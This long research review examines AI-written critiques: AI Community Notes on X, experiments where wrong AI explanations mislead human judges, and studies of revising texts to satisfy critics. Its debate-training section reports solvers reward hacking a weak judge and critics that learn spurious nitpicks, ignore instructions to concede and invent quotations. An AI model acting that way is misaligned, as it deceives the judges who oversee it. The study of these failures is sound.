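AI writers choose from feeds of posts that users have already questioned. People also write about obscure posts that few raters will see, and kinds of posts that AI writers mostly ignore, such as cryptocurrency scams. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes do in general. Much of the AI lead in R Street's figures therefore probably comes from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes.

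R Street also counts only notes that received a verdict, and finds that 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's data gives 92% and 81%, a smaller AI lead. Raters seem to reject AI notes less often. However, this measure excludes notes still awaiting a verdict, and a writer can improve its score by deleting notes before raters judge them unhelpful, as the Community Writer does.

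R Street also estimates that X would display 6,193 more AI notes if enough people rated 7,040 notes that had too few ratings. This assumes that these notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, but raters may have skipped many of them because they saw little need for a note.

### True but unnecessary notes

In both studies, raters faulted AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes. In R Street's data, raters who marked a note as not helpful gave "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time for AI notes and 42.4% for human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, where raters could also choose this reason for notes they found somewhat helpful, the figures on matching posts were 36.6% for AI notes and 25.7% for human notes.

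AI-written context notes are often accurate, but some miss the point of the post. One correctly stated that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Others corrected jokes or entertainment clips. Nathan Young, who developed an early AI note writer, reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had been seen more than 700,000 times in three weeks. According to R Street, Young's first version produced too many mediocre notes, and it improved after he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

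Li and Bakker's AI writer also checked whether each post needed a note, and it rejected more than a third of them. Raters still found its notes unnecessary more often than human-written ones. Judging whether an omission matters seems to be as hard for AI writers on X as it was for the critics of political claims, and the human raters remove nitpicks that the software lets through.

### Missing context and factual errors

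Some notes on X correct a false statement, and others supply a fact that a true statement leaves out. Writers have to say what is wrong with a post, and R Street counted their answers. AI writers ticked "missing important context" for 80.3% of their notes, compared with 59.5% for human writers. They ticked "factual error" for 67.9% of their notes, compared with 58.1% for human writers.

Writers can tick several boxes, so these categories overlap. At least 48% of AI notes had both labels, and at most 32% were marked for missing context but not for a factual error. The labels also record only the writer's opinion, and a note on an old video presented as new could reasonably carry either one.

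None of these studies separately reports how often notes succeed on posts that are accurate but incomplete, so their figures can't show how well AI writers handle such posts. AI writers may do much better on fabricated quotations and miscaptioned videos, where a search can find the original. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its clearest advantages on health claims and conspiracy theories, subjects with plenty of authoritative sources.

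The notes can also leave things out. Among raters in Li and Bakker's study who weren't fully satisfied with a note, 38% said the AI note missed key points, compared with 39% for human notes.

### A draft that misled people anyway

In October 2025 the television channel MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the video was from 2017, but the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, confirmed that it showed the October protest.

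The rating system worked as intended, since the note never won approval and X never displayed it under the post. But contributors can see proposed notes, and someone took a screenshot of this one. The screenshot spread, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. Cruz later deleted his post. The AI writer eventually proposed another note that admitted the mistake.

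Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reports that Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote 174 helpful notes that autumn, more than any other writer. It had written 1,143 notes in all, of which 15% were helpful. The leading human writer had 105 helpful notes out of 443, or 24%.

CJR found other errors that raters stopped. One AI note about an incident in September 2025 said it happened after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen. The models seem to have relied on outdated training data instead of searching. The No Kings case is more worrying for anyone who plans to have humans filter an AI critic's output, because it shows that a rejected critique can still do harm if people can see it before raters decide.

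### Approval is not accuracy

A "helpful" rating shows that people with different views approved of a note, but they can agree on something false, especially when a wrong explanation is persuasive. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the filter, but the study covers one subject and predates the AI writers.

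None of the studies of AI notes described here checked a sample of the notes against the facts. Li and Bakker's raters said that AI notes had better sources and more neutral language. When they rated a note less than fully favourably, they called it incorrect about equally often for AI notes (24.0% of such ratings) and human notes (22.6%). AI notes may therefore have been rated higher for their sources and tone without being more accurate.

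The difference between approval and accuracy could matter more as AI writers improve. X trains one of the Community Writer's models on what raters have found helpful, uses another to predict their verdict, and sets quotas by the results. These practices reward notes that win approval. Accuracy helps, but so do a calm tone and a link to Reuters, and raters can't always check whether the linked article supports the note.

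### What a note costs

None of these studies gives the cost of generating an AI note. Li and Bakker say only that their budget for model calls determined the size of their study. A note is probably cheap to generate, since the medical pipeline cost at most 45 cents for a much longer text.

The raters' time costs far more, even though X doesn't pay for it. R Street found that AI notes took about 304 ratings for each one X displayed, and human notes about 908. If a rating takes a minute and a half and a volunteer's time is worth $15 an hour, as R Street assumes, each displayed AI note took 7.6 hours of rating, worth $114, and each displayed human note took nearly 23 hours, worth about $340. The difference again depends partly on which posts the two groups write about.

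R Street also estimates that AI writers did fact-checking work worth $577,000 to $3.4 million in seven months, assuming each note would take a professional 20 minutes to two hours. That estimate includes the 82% of notes that X didn't display. The 5,673 displayed notes would be worth about $104,000 to $625,000. R Street values the time spent on ratings that called an AI note unnecessary at $103,500, which would offset nearly all of the benefit at the low end.

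## When a wrong critique persuades the person judging

Community Notes shows each critique to raters who usually disagree with one another, and most critiques don't pass. Someone who reads a press release with one AI critique beside it has no such filter and has to notice alone if the critique is wrong. In experiments with fact-checks, teaching videos and mammograms, people noticed about half the time or less.

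### How a wrong critique misleads

Suppose a town states in a leaflet that its tap water met every legal limit last year, and the test results confirm this. A critic can still make the leaflet look misleading.

The critic might present a true but irrelevant fact as decisive, such as "The leaflet hides the fact that the water company paid a fine last year." The company did pay a fine, but for filing its accounts late. Fact-checking the critique won't help because the fine is real, so the judge has to ask what it was for.

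The critic might also invent an omission, such as "The leaflet leaves out a failed lead test at a primary school." If there was no such test, the judge can't find that out by rereading the leaflet. The judge would have to go through the results from every school to disprove a claim the critic made in one sentence. An invented fact about the world outside the text takes much longer to rule out than a false claim about what the text contains. For example, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reviewer who complains that a paper lacks a certain kind of experiment when the paper contains one, which anyone can check by searching the paper.

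A long critique can mislead the judge even if every point in it is fair. If a critic writes two pages on the age of the pipes, the taste of chlorine and the dates of the samples, the judge may weigh those points one by one and end up deciding how many are serious instead of whether the water is safe. The judge is also less likely to think of anything the critic didn't mention.

### Explanations that persuade even when they are wrong

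Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, ran the fullest test of how a wrong AI argument affects readers. Their system, ED2D, labels claims as true or false and shows readers the debate behind the label. It adds a search for evidence to D2D, the older debate system that Tang's group compared with RADAR. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents argue fixed sides, using passages from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of judging agents scores both teams on qualities such as factuality and clarity.

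One debate was about whether flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air. The team arguing against the claim warned that the issue could distract people from better-established routes of infection. Even if true, this has no bearing on whether flushing releases germs, and the judging agents sided with the other team.

ED2D correctly classified 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated in the first half of 2025. It labeled 49 of the 252 false claims true and 50 of the 196 true claims false.

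For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 200 native English speakers. Half of them saw only claims that ED2D had labeled correctly, and the other half saw only claims that it had got wrong. Within each half, four groups of 25 people saw different things:

- the claim alone
- the claim with ED2D's verdict, debate and evidence
- the claim with the Snopes fact-check
- the claim with both explanations

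Each person judged ten true and ten false claims. They also rated from 1 to 7 how far they believed each claim, how willing they would be to share it, and how well it fitted their own values. The researchers warned them that some explanations might come from an unreliable AI, and paid bonuses for right answers. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly:

| Claims | Claim alone | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
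|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was right, its explanations raised accuracy by 17 points on false claims and 14 on true ones. Han and colleagues call this comparable to human experts, although Snopes did 5 to 8 points better. Some of the benefit carried over to ten new claims that people judged without explanations. Those who had seen ED2D's explanations were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had seen none. The paper reports 78.6% for the Snopes group, but its separate figures for true and false claims average 82%.

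When ED2D was wrong, it lowered people's accuracy by 18 points on false claims and 17 on true ones. Its wrong explanations therefore moved people about as far as its correct ones. Average belief in false claims that ED2D had called true rose from 3.80 to 4.44, and willingness to share them rose from 3.09 to 3.55. Belief in true claims that it had called false fell from 4.28 to 2.95.

An accurate explanation from Snopes only partly offset the effect of a wrong ED2D explanation. Adding the wrong explanation to the Snopes one cut accuracy from 81% to 68% on false claims and from 83% to 76% on true ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the system can reinforce misconceptions even beside an accurate human explanation. That is true compared with Snopes alone, but people who saw both explanations were still more accurate than people who saw neither, and they believed the false claims less (3.35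 compared with 3.80).

Whether ED2D helps overall depends on how often it is right. If we weight the figures in the table by its record on the 448 claims, average accuracy is 65% with no explanation, 73% with ED2D, 86% with Snopes and 86% with both. People who had the expert fact-check from Snopes would thus have gained nothing on average from also seeing ED2D's explanation. A right explanation raised their accuracy by about 3 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 10, so ED2D would have to be right about 77% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy overall. People who had only ED2D would have been more accurate if they had copied its verdicts, which were right 78% of the time.

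These are rough estimates, since the groups were small and the two halves judged different claims. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the verdict, because no group saw ED2D's verdict without the debate. All the claims were either true or false, so nobody had to decide whether an omission was material.

### How often experts catch a wrong AI judgement

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted flaws in the AI's feedback, whereas Saunders's team had planted them in the summaries that people reviewed. Their system, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten of these qualities by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could change their own ratings.

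The researchers told them that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors. Each planted score was at least two points away from the AI's real one. After screening, 26 valid errors remained, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an error as caught if they rated their agreement 1 or 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's correct outputs. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores but 40% of the overly harsh ones. That difference could be due to chance, but harsh errors are the kind an overzealous critic makes.

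The catch rate for invented omissions is probably lower. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself, whereas an omission usually concerns facts outside the text. In one real case, EduPanel correctly flagged a video on meiosis for putting DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had commented that they didn't know enough to judge. People who need an AI to notice such a mistake can't easily tell when the AI is wrong about one.

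Catching an error is not the same as resisting it, so the paper also measured how people changed their ratings. It reports a misdirection rate of 17% and a constructive-adoption rate of 16%, which look like equal amounts of harm and benefit. They aren't, because the first is a share of revised ratings and the second is a share of all ratings:

| | Planted errors | Correct AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
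| All individual ratings | 312 | 960 |
| Ratings that experts revised | 21%, about 66 | 17%, about 163 |
| Revisions towards a planted error and away from the reference score | 17% of revisions, about 11 | – |
| Constructive adoptions of the AI's view | – | 16% of all ratings, about 154 |
| The same as a share of all ratings | about 4% | 16% |

When both rates use the same denominator, the AI led experts to a better rating about four times as often as a planted error led them to a worse one. Both outcomes were rare because the experts usually didn't change their ratings.

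The experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the video traits where the researchers hadn't tampered with the AI's output. This doesn't establish that the AI helped, because no comparison group rated everything twice without it, and the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. When the reference scores were based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10.

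The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's comments. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Greater consistency is often good, but people who read the same comment can also agree on a mistake.

### Four readers of one critique

Wang and colleagues saw a similar narrowing of ratings in a small trial of a new way to organise peer review. Four reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rated a paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the conference had rejected it. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without giving a rating. Four new researchers then read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. They could also open the paper, and two did.

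Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored all four raters near the borderline by influencing which strengths and weaknesses they considered. The result fits that explanation, but a trial with four people and one paper is too small to establish it, and nobody rated the paper with a different critique or with none. The new raters may also have been more alike than the original reviewers, and a long list of strengths and weaknesses naturally reads like a description of a borderline paper.

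All four found the work easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought the quality had suffered and worried that the AI critique might itself be biased. When ChatGPT rated the paper from the same critique, it gave an 8. So people may weigh the same points differently, even if a critique determines which points they consider.

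### Wrong advice in radiology

The largest measured effects come from medicine, where the advice is a suggested diagnosis rather than an argument. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) write in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. They cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which less experienced radiologists were affected even more.

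In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category every time. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

| Experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
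|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it made an image seem more suspicious than it was, an error equivalent to a critic's false alarm.

These figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30% of the main set. The study compares images with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without AI.

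A newer pilot study made that second comparison, using a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined the same images first alone and then, six weeks later, with AI prompts marking suspicious areas. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. On 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. Since everyone used the AI second, practice may explain some of that improvement.

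This suggests that a critic of texts can mislead readers as much by saying nothing about a serious omission as by raising a false objection. Readers who assume the critic would have mentioned any such omission may search less carefully themselves. A long list of minor complaints could have the same effect by making the critic look thorough.

How far people trust an AI opinion varies with the setting, and not all the radiology results show blind trust. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. The readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person)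 because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

### Rewarding a critic for winning

Nobody had trained the AI systems in these experiments to persuade their particular readers. Training could make wrong critiques harder to resist, because a critic's reward usually depends on the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge reads a text and its critique eight times and rejects the text six times. In a zero-sum game, the critic's reward is 0.75, whether the text was flawed or sound. If confident critiques win more often, training will favour them even when they are wrong. Trying many prompts for a critic and keeping the one that wins most often creates a milder version of the same pressure.

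Similar problems had appeared before anyone trained strong models to debate. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback can reward convincing answers that contain factual errors. Early debate training looked more promising. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other, with no such gain when a single adviser was trained to persuade the judge.

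Two studies from 2026 trained stronger models and got different results. Kenton's group at Google DeepMind used competition-style maths problems so it could measure accuracy without using the right answers in training. One model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which was kept fixed during training, judged whether each solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic, and the solver was rewarded when the judge approved its solution.

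Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). The judge's approval of its answers kept rising while their accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver held its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, and also to nitpick the wording of the problems. In some runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but the reward overrode them and the critic behaved the same way in the end. The objections of a critic like RADAR's Scientist may be informative because it is free to agree, but it would probably stop agreeing if developers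 rewarded it for winning.

The critic also needed a limit on length. In trial runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the contest balanced but prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

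The second study, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar design. In Kenton's account, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and exploitation of the judge got worse. The two studies used different models and problems. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and the team had limited how long it could reason, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

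The findings conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies the solver improved and a critic that was too weakly constrained exploited the judge. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept a dishonest critic, because users never see its critiques. Someone who wants to warn readers about omissions can't accept one, because those readers would see the critiques.

An alternative is to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this where the answers were known. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The approach also requires a set of texts whose material omissions are already known, which few fields have.

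### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to have people judge the text before they read the critique. The EduPanel experts did this, and planted errors misdirected only about 4% of their ratings. ED2D's readers did not judge first, and wrong explanations lowered their accuracy by 17 or 18 points. This is weak evidence, because the two studies differ in many other ways and neither compared the two orders directly. In the mammography pilot, an unaided reading six weeks earlier didn't protect the readers, so the first judgement may have to be fresh or on record when people read the critique. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend the same order for clinicians who check an AI judge. The main drawback is the extra time. Wang's reviewers found their task easier than an ordinary review largely because they could start from the critique, and judging first would remove much of that advantage.

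Requiring critics to quote evidence for each objection works well against invented omissions. A critic who alleges a failed lead test would have to produce the test report. But the quotations need checking. When Kenton's group weakened the judge until it could hardly reason for itself, the critic often made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. The story debates avoided this problem because software marked which quotations were genuine. Evidence also has to be relevant, and quoting an irrelevant fact can make it look more important. ED2D's wrong explanations came with retrieved evidence and still persuaded people. A judge who takes an objection as testimony, as some of Elasky's model judges seem to have done, may also read the quotation uncritically.

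A reply from the author's side is the most direct answer to an irrelevant fact, since the water company can say what the fine was for. Elasky's team found that rebuttals added nothing measurable, and Kenton's early tests with the normal judge showed the same. With the weakened judge, however, letting the solver reply kept the judge more reliable and made the solver more accurate. The results almost matched those of the normal judge without a reply. Replies seem to help most when judges can't check an objection themselves, as is usual for someone reading about an unfamiliar subject. But the solver also became more emphatic and accusatory when it could reply.

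ED2D's experiment offers the strongest evidence for countering a wrong argument with a source from outside the debate. When people saw the Snopes fact-check beside a wrong AI explanation, their accuracy was 24 to 26 points higher than with the wrong explanation alone. That is the largest benefit of any remedy here, but it requires an independent expert who has already investigated the claim. ED2D's own debates included rebuttals from both sides, but its wrong verdicts still misled people.

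Using several judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, voting made human judges more accurate, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

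Voting can also make a verdict less accurate when all the judges read the same wrong critique. In ED2D's results on false claims, people were right 80.4% of the time when the explanation was right and 42% of the time when it was wrong. If three such people read the same explanation and vote without talking to each other, the majority is right 90% of the time when the explanation is right, but only 38% of the time when it is wrong. Voting strengthens whatever effect the critique has on the average reader. It would be safer to show the critique to some judges and only the text to others, then look more closely at the cases where the two groups disagree.

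## Rewriting a text to satisfy its critic

A wrong critique can lead a person to the wrong verdict, but it doesn't change the text. Many AI systems instead send the critique straight back to the model that wrote the text and tell it to revise, so a wrong critique can damage a sound text. In 2022, Saunders's team found that revision did harm with their smallest models, and studies from 2026 measure how large the damage is.

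### One critic, with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work for the company Hosho, ran the main test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave one critic, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instructions under two conditions. In one, it saw only the answer, or on some tasks the answer and the question. In the other, it also saw the material the answer had to be consistent with, such as a source article or the user's instructions.

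In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. The critic read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it also had the passages, it objected that the first one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, an omission that the reply's wording doesn't reveal.

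Using a more expensive model as the critic didn't make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims with human labels, three models had a balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

### Acting on the complaints

The researchers then let models revise their own answers in response to the critic. Their largest test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as a required length or keyword. Two small open models had written 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in all. They also ran the loop on 300 factual questions from HaluEval and 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The table shows the share of constraints met or answers correct after one revision:

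| Feedback | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Critic without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No critique, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Critic with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The program that scored the answers produced the perfect report. It listed which constraints had failed for the instruction task, but for the other two tasks it indicated only that an answer was wrong.

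On instructions, the models fixed about as many constraints with the uninformed critic's complaints (90) as when simply told to revise (98), but they broke 331 with the complaints and 56 without them. In 185 of the 331 cases, the critic had complained about a constraint that the response already met. The other 146 came from edits aimed at something else. In a test on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each of three rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

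An uninformed critic was clearly worse than no critic on only one of the three tasks, and the evidence of harm is weaker on the other two. On factual questions, the drop after uninformed criticism was larger than chance would explain, but no different from the drop when models were only told to revise. On arithmetic, the drop after uninformed criticism was within noise, and telling models only to revise did far more damage.

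That task was also stricter than ordinary use, because the critic saw neither the instruction nor the constraints. In a later run, the critic saw the user's request without the constraints, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

Having the material didn't guarantee useful complaints either. Given the full instruction, Gemini still complained about 52% of the constraints that responses already met, and its feedback did little better than a bare instruction to revise. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a better critic. Its feedback raised scores by 7, 16 and 6 points on the three tasks when it had the material, but scores fell by 9, 7 and 4 points when it didn't.

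### What a critic has to see

To find out which material helps, Kumar and colleagues used answers in which people had marked the errors:

| What the critic saw | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 12.4 |
| The answer and a wrong document | 76% | 20.9 |
| The answer and its true source | 92% | 7.5 |

The wrong document was the source for a different answer and was about as long as the right one. The critic found more errors with the wrong document than with no document, but apparently only because it flagged much more text. All the false-alarm counts are high partly because the researchers pooled complaints from three runs.

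A critic can check what a text states without seeing the whole source. In a separate test, the researchers gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The critic kept 98% of its recall, while false alarms rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms to 2.9 and barely lowered recall.

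The 11% result probably doesn't carry over to omissions, because the selection starts from the text's claims, and a fact on a subject the text never mentions may not be near any of them. The medical pipeline avoided this problem by listing facts from the transcript before looking at the note.

Giving a critic a correct answer can also mislead it. For news summaries, giving the critic the article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.57 to 0.77. Adding a good human-written summary beside the article lowered it to 0.62 and removed 82% of the gain in precision. The critic flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%, probably because good summaries select different facts and the critic treated anything absent from the human summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

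An omission critic given a model summary could make the opposite mistake and report every fact in that summary as missing from the text. A list of important facts would be a safer guide than one example of a good text.

### Predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues based their work on cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. In that theory, a regulator that senses only errors, and not their causes, can never correct them perfectly. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction.

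Most of the numerical predictions failed. The researchers expected the source to help more on questions that allow more varied answers, but found no such relationship. They also predicted the wrong order for the kinds of feedback on IFEval. After seeing those results, they proposed that feedback helps more when a larger share of its complaints is correct. This held on the other two tasks, but each comparison had only three kinds of feedback, so the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six.

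These failures don't invalidate the measured losses, because a program counted the constraints and the prediction that uninformed criticism would do harm on IFEval was one of those that held. But they mean developers can't use the theory to predict how large the loss will be on a new task. The explanation based on precision is plausible, but it needs to be tested with more kinds of feedback. Outsiders also can't confirm when the researchers wrote their predictions, which they kept in a private repository.

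### Guessing what is missing

None of these experiments asked a critic to find material omissions in an article or report, so applying them to that task requires inference. For example, a critic that reads a town's leaflet on tap water without the test results can only guess at what such leaflets tend to leave out, such as lead in old pipes, private wells or samples taken in summer. If the author doesn't have the results either, the author can ignore the guess, invent an answer, or add a sentence saying the leaflet doesn't cover the point. Five such sentences of 25 words each would expand a 150-word leaflet to 275 words without adding any facts about the water.

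Something similar happened in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Models reviewed single paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, then revised them to answer their own reviews. They couldn't see the rest of the paper and weren't allowed to add results. After one round, the revisions contained many qualifications with no basis in the original paragraph, and some withdrew the authors' claims:

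| Model | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words | Claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 1.87 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.42 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 1.2% |

By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When the models only polished the text, they added almost no qualifications and withdrew almost no claims.

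Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's changes to 48 claims against the full papers. The rewrites came from a milder test without a written review. Both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The qualifications the model added were less often warranted. Of 60 that the students checked, both called 16 warranted and 36 redundant.

An AI critic may not object to unnecessary qualifications. When Liao and colleagues had a model delete qualifications, AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by 0.8 points out of 10. Four human readers found the versions with more qualifications harder to read, although they understood both versions equally well. Revising a text until an AI reviewer approves it could therefore preserve qualifications that make it harder to read.

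Revision also added hedges when the critic had the material. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of AI agents wrote reports on 43 laptops from their specifications and customer reviews. In one version of the team, a manager agent could order revisions. The second drafts kept 88% of the first drafts' text but were 38 words longer and had about two more hedging words per 1,000. The final reports had 53% more hedges than those from teams where no manager could order revisions, although they were not longer on average.

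Those teams also used 51.5% more tokens, and AI judges rated their reports slightly lower. Two human raters disagreed about which reports were better. Agachan and colleagues recommend ordering a revision only for a problem that can be checked, such as a missing section or a claim that fails verification.

Another remedy is to filter objections before the writer sees them. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had a model expand 25 business drafts into reports. The writing model added 59 defensive statements when it wrote directly, but two when a separate model first selected the objections that readers were likely to raise. The share of the draft's claims that survived rose from 80% to 93%. Showing the writing model every objection with its probability didn't work. It still included one objection marked as 10% likely, despite instructions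 to ignore such points.

Chang also found that writers sometimes invented details when a reviewer asked for more information, which is worse than hedging. Telling them not to go beyond the available evidence stopped this. The study is small, and a model did all the scoring.

### When the complaint is right

Revising a text to fix a real omission can make it worse. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested five AI research agents on long reports, asking each to add one item that an expert checklist required and the report lacked. The agents added more than 90% of the requested items, but about 31% of the items they had already covered got worse or disappeared. Overall coverage fell for four of the five agents. For OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points.

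A separate editing model reduced the damage to covered items from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent, although its citations still got worse. Agents also did better when they received several requests together, so collecting complaints before revising is probably best.

Broader feedback worked better in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A model with access to the checklist results described two or three gaps in the research, and the agent searched again and rewrote its report. One round raised scores by 8 to 15 points out of 100. A second round raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by another 4 points but lowered GPT-4.1's by 5. Asking the agent to reflect and revise without outside feedback achieved almost nothing.

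Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a report already satisfies a share s of the checklist, and a revision fills a share a of the gaps but loses a share b of what was there, the net change is

a(1 − s) − b·s

which is positive only if s is below a / (a + b). In the first round, GPT-4.1 filled 37% of the gaps and lost 17% of the satisfied items, so revision would help any report below about 69%. Its reports averaged 52%. In the second round it filled 27% and lost 24%, which lowered the limit to 54%, but the reports had already reached 62%. By the same calculation, the uninformed critic on IFEval could have helped only responses that met fewer than about 59% of their constraints, and they already met 84%. The better a text is, the more a careless revision is likely to cost.

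Revision can still be worthwhile when half the complaints are wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model check each claim in medical answers against European guidelines and another rewrite the rejected claims. Only 284 of the checker's 606 initial rejections identified real errors. Of 75 distinct claims that the checker wrongly rejected, 15 became false when rewritten. Even so, only 1.7% of the 1,920 final answers contained a real error that the checker still flagged.

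That figure leaves out errors that the checker never noticed. An expert's review of 100 accepted claims suggests that the checker missed around 450 errors, more than it caught, though the true number could be anywhere from 95 to 963. Rewriting also removed sound content. Of 18 claims that were medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, 11 survived only in a weaker form that the checker accepted. Revising a text to satisfy a claim checker can therefore create omissions that the checker won't detect.
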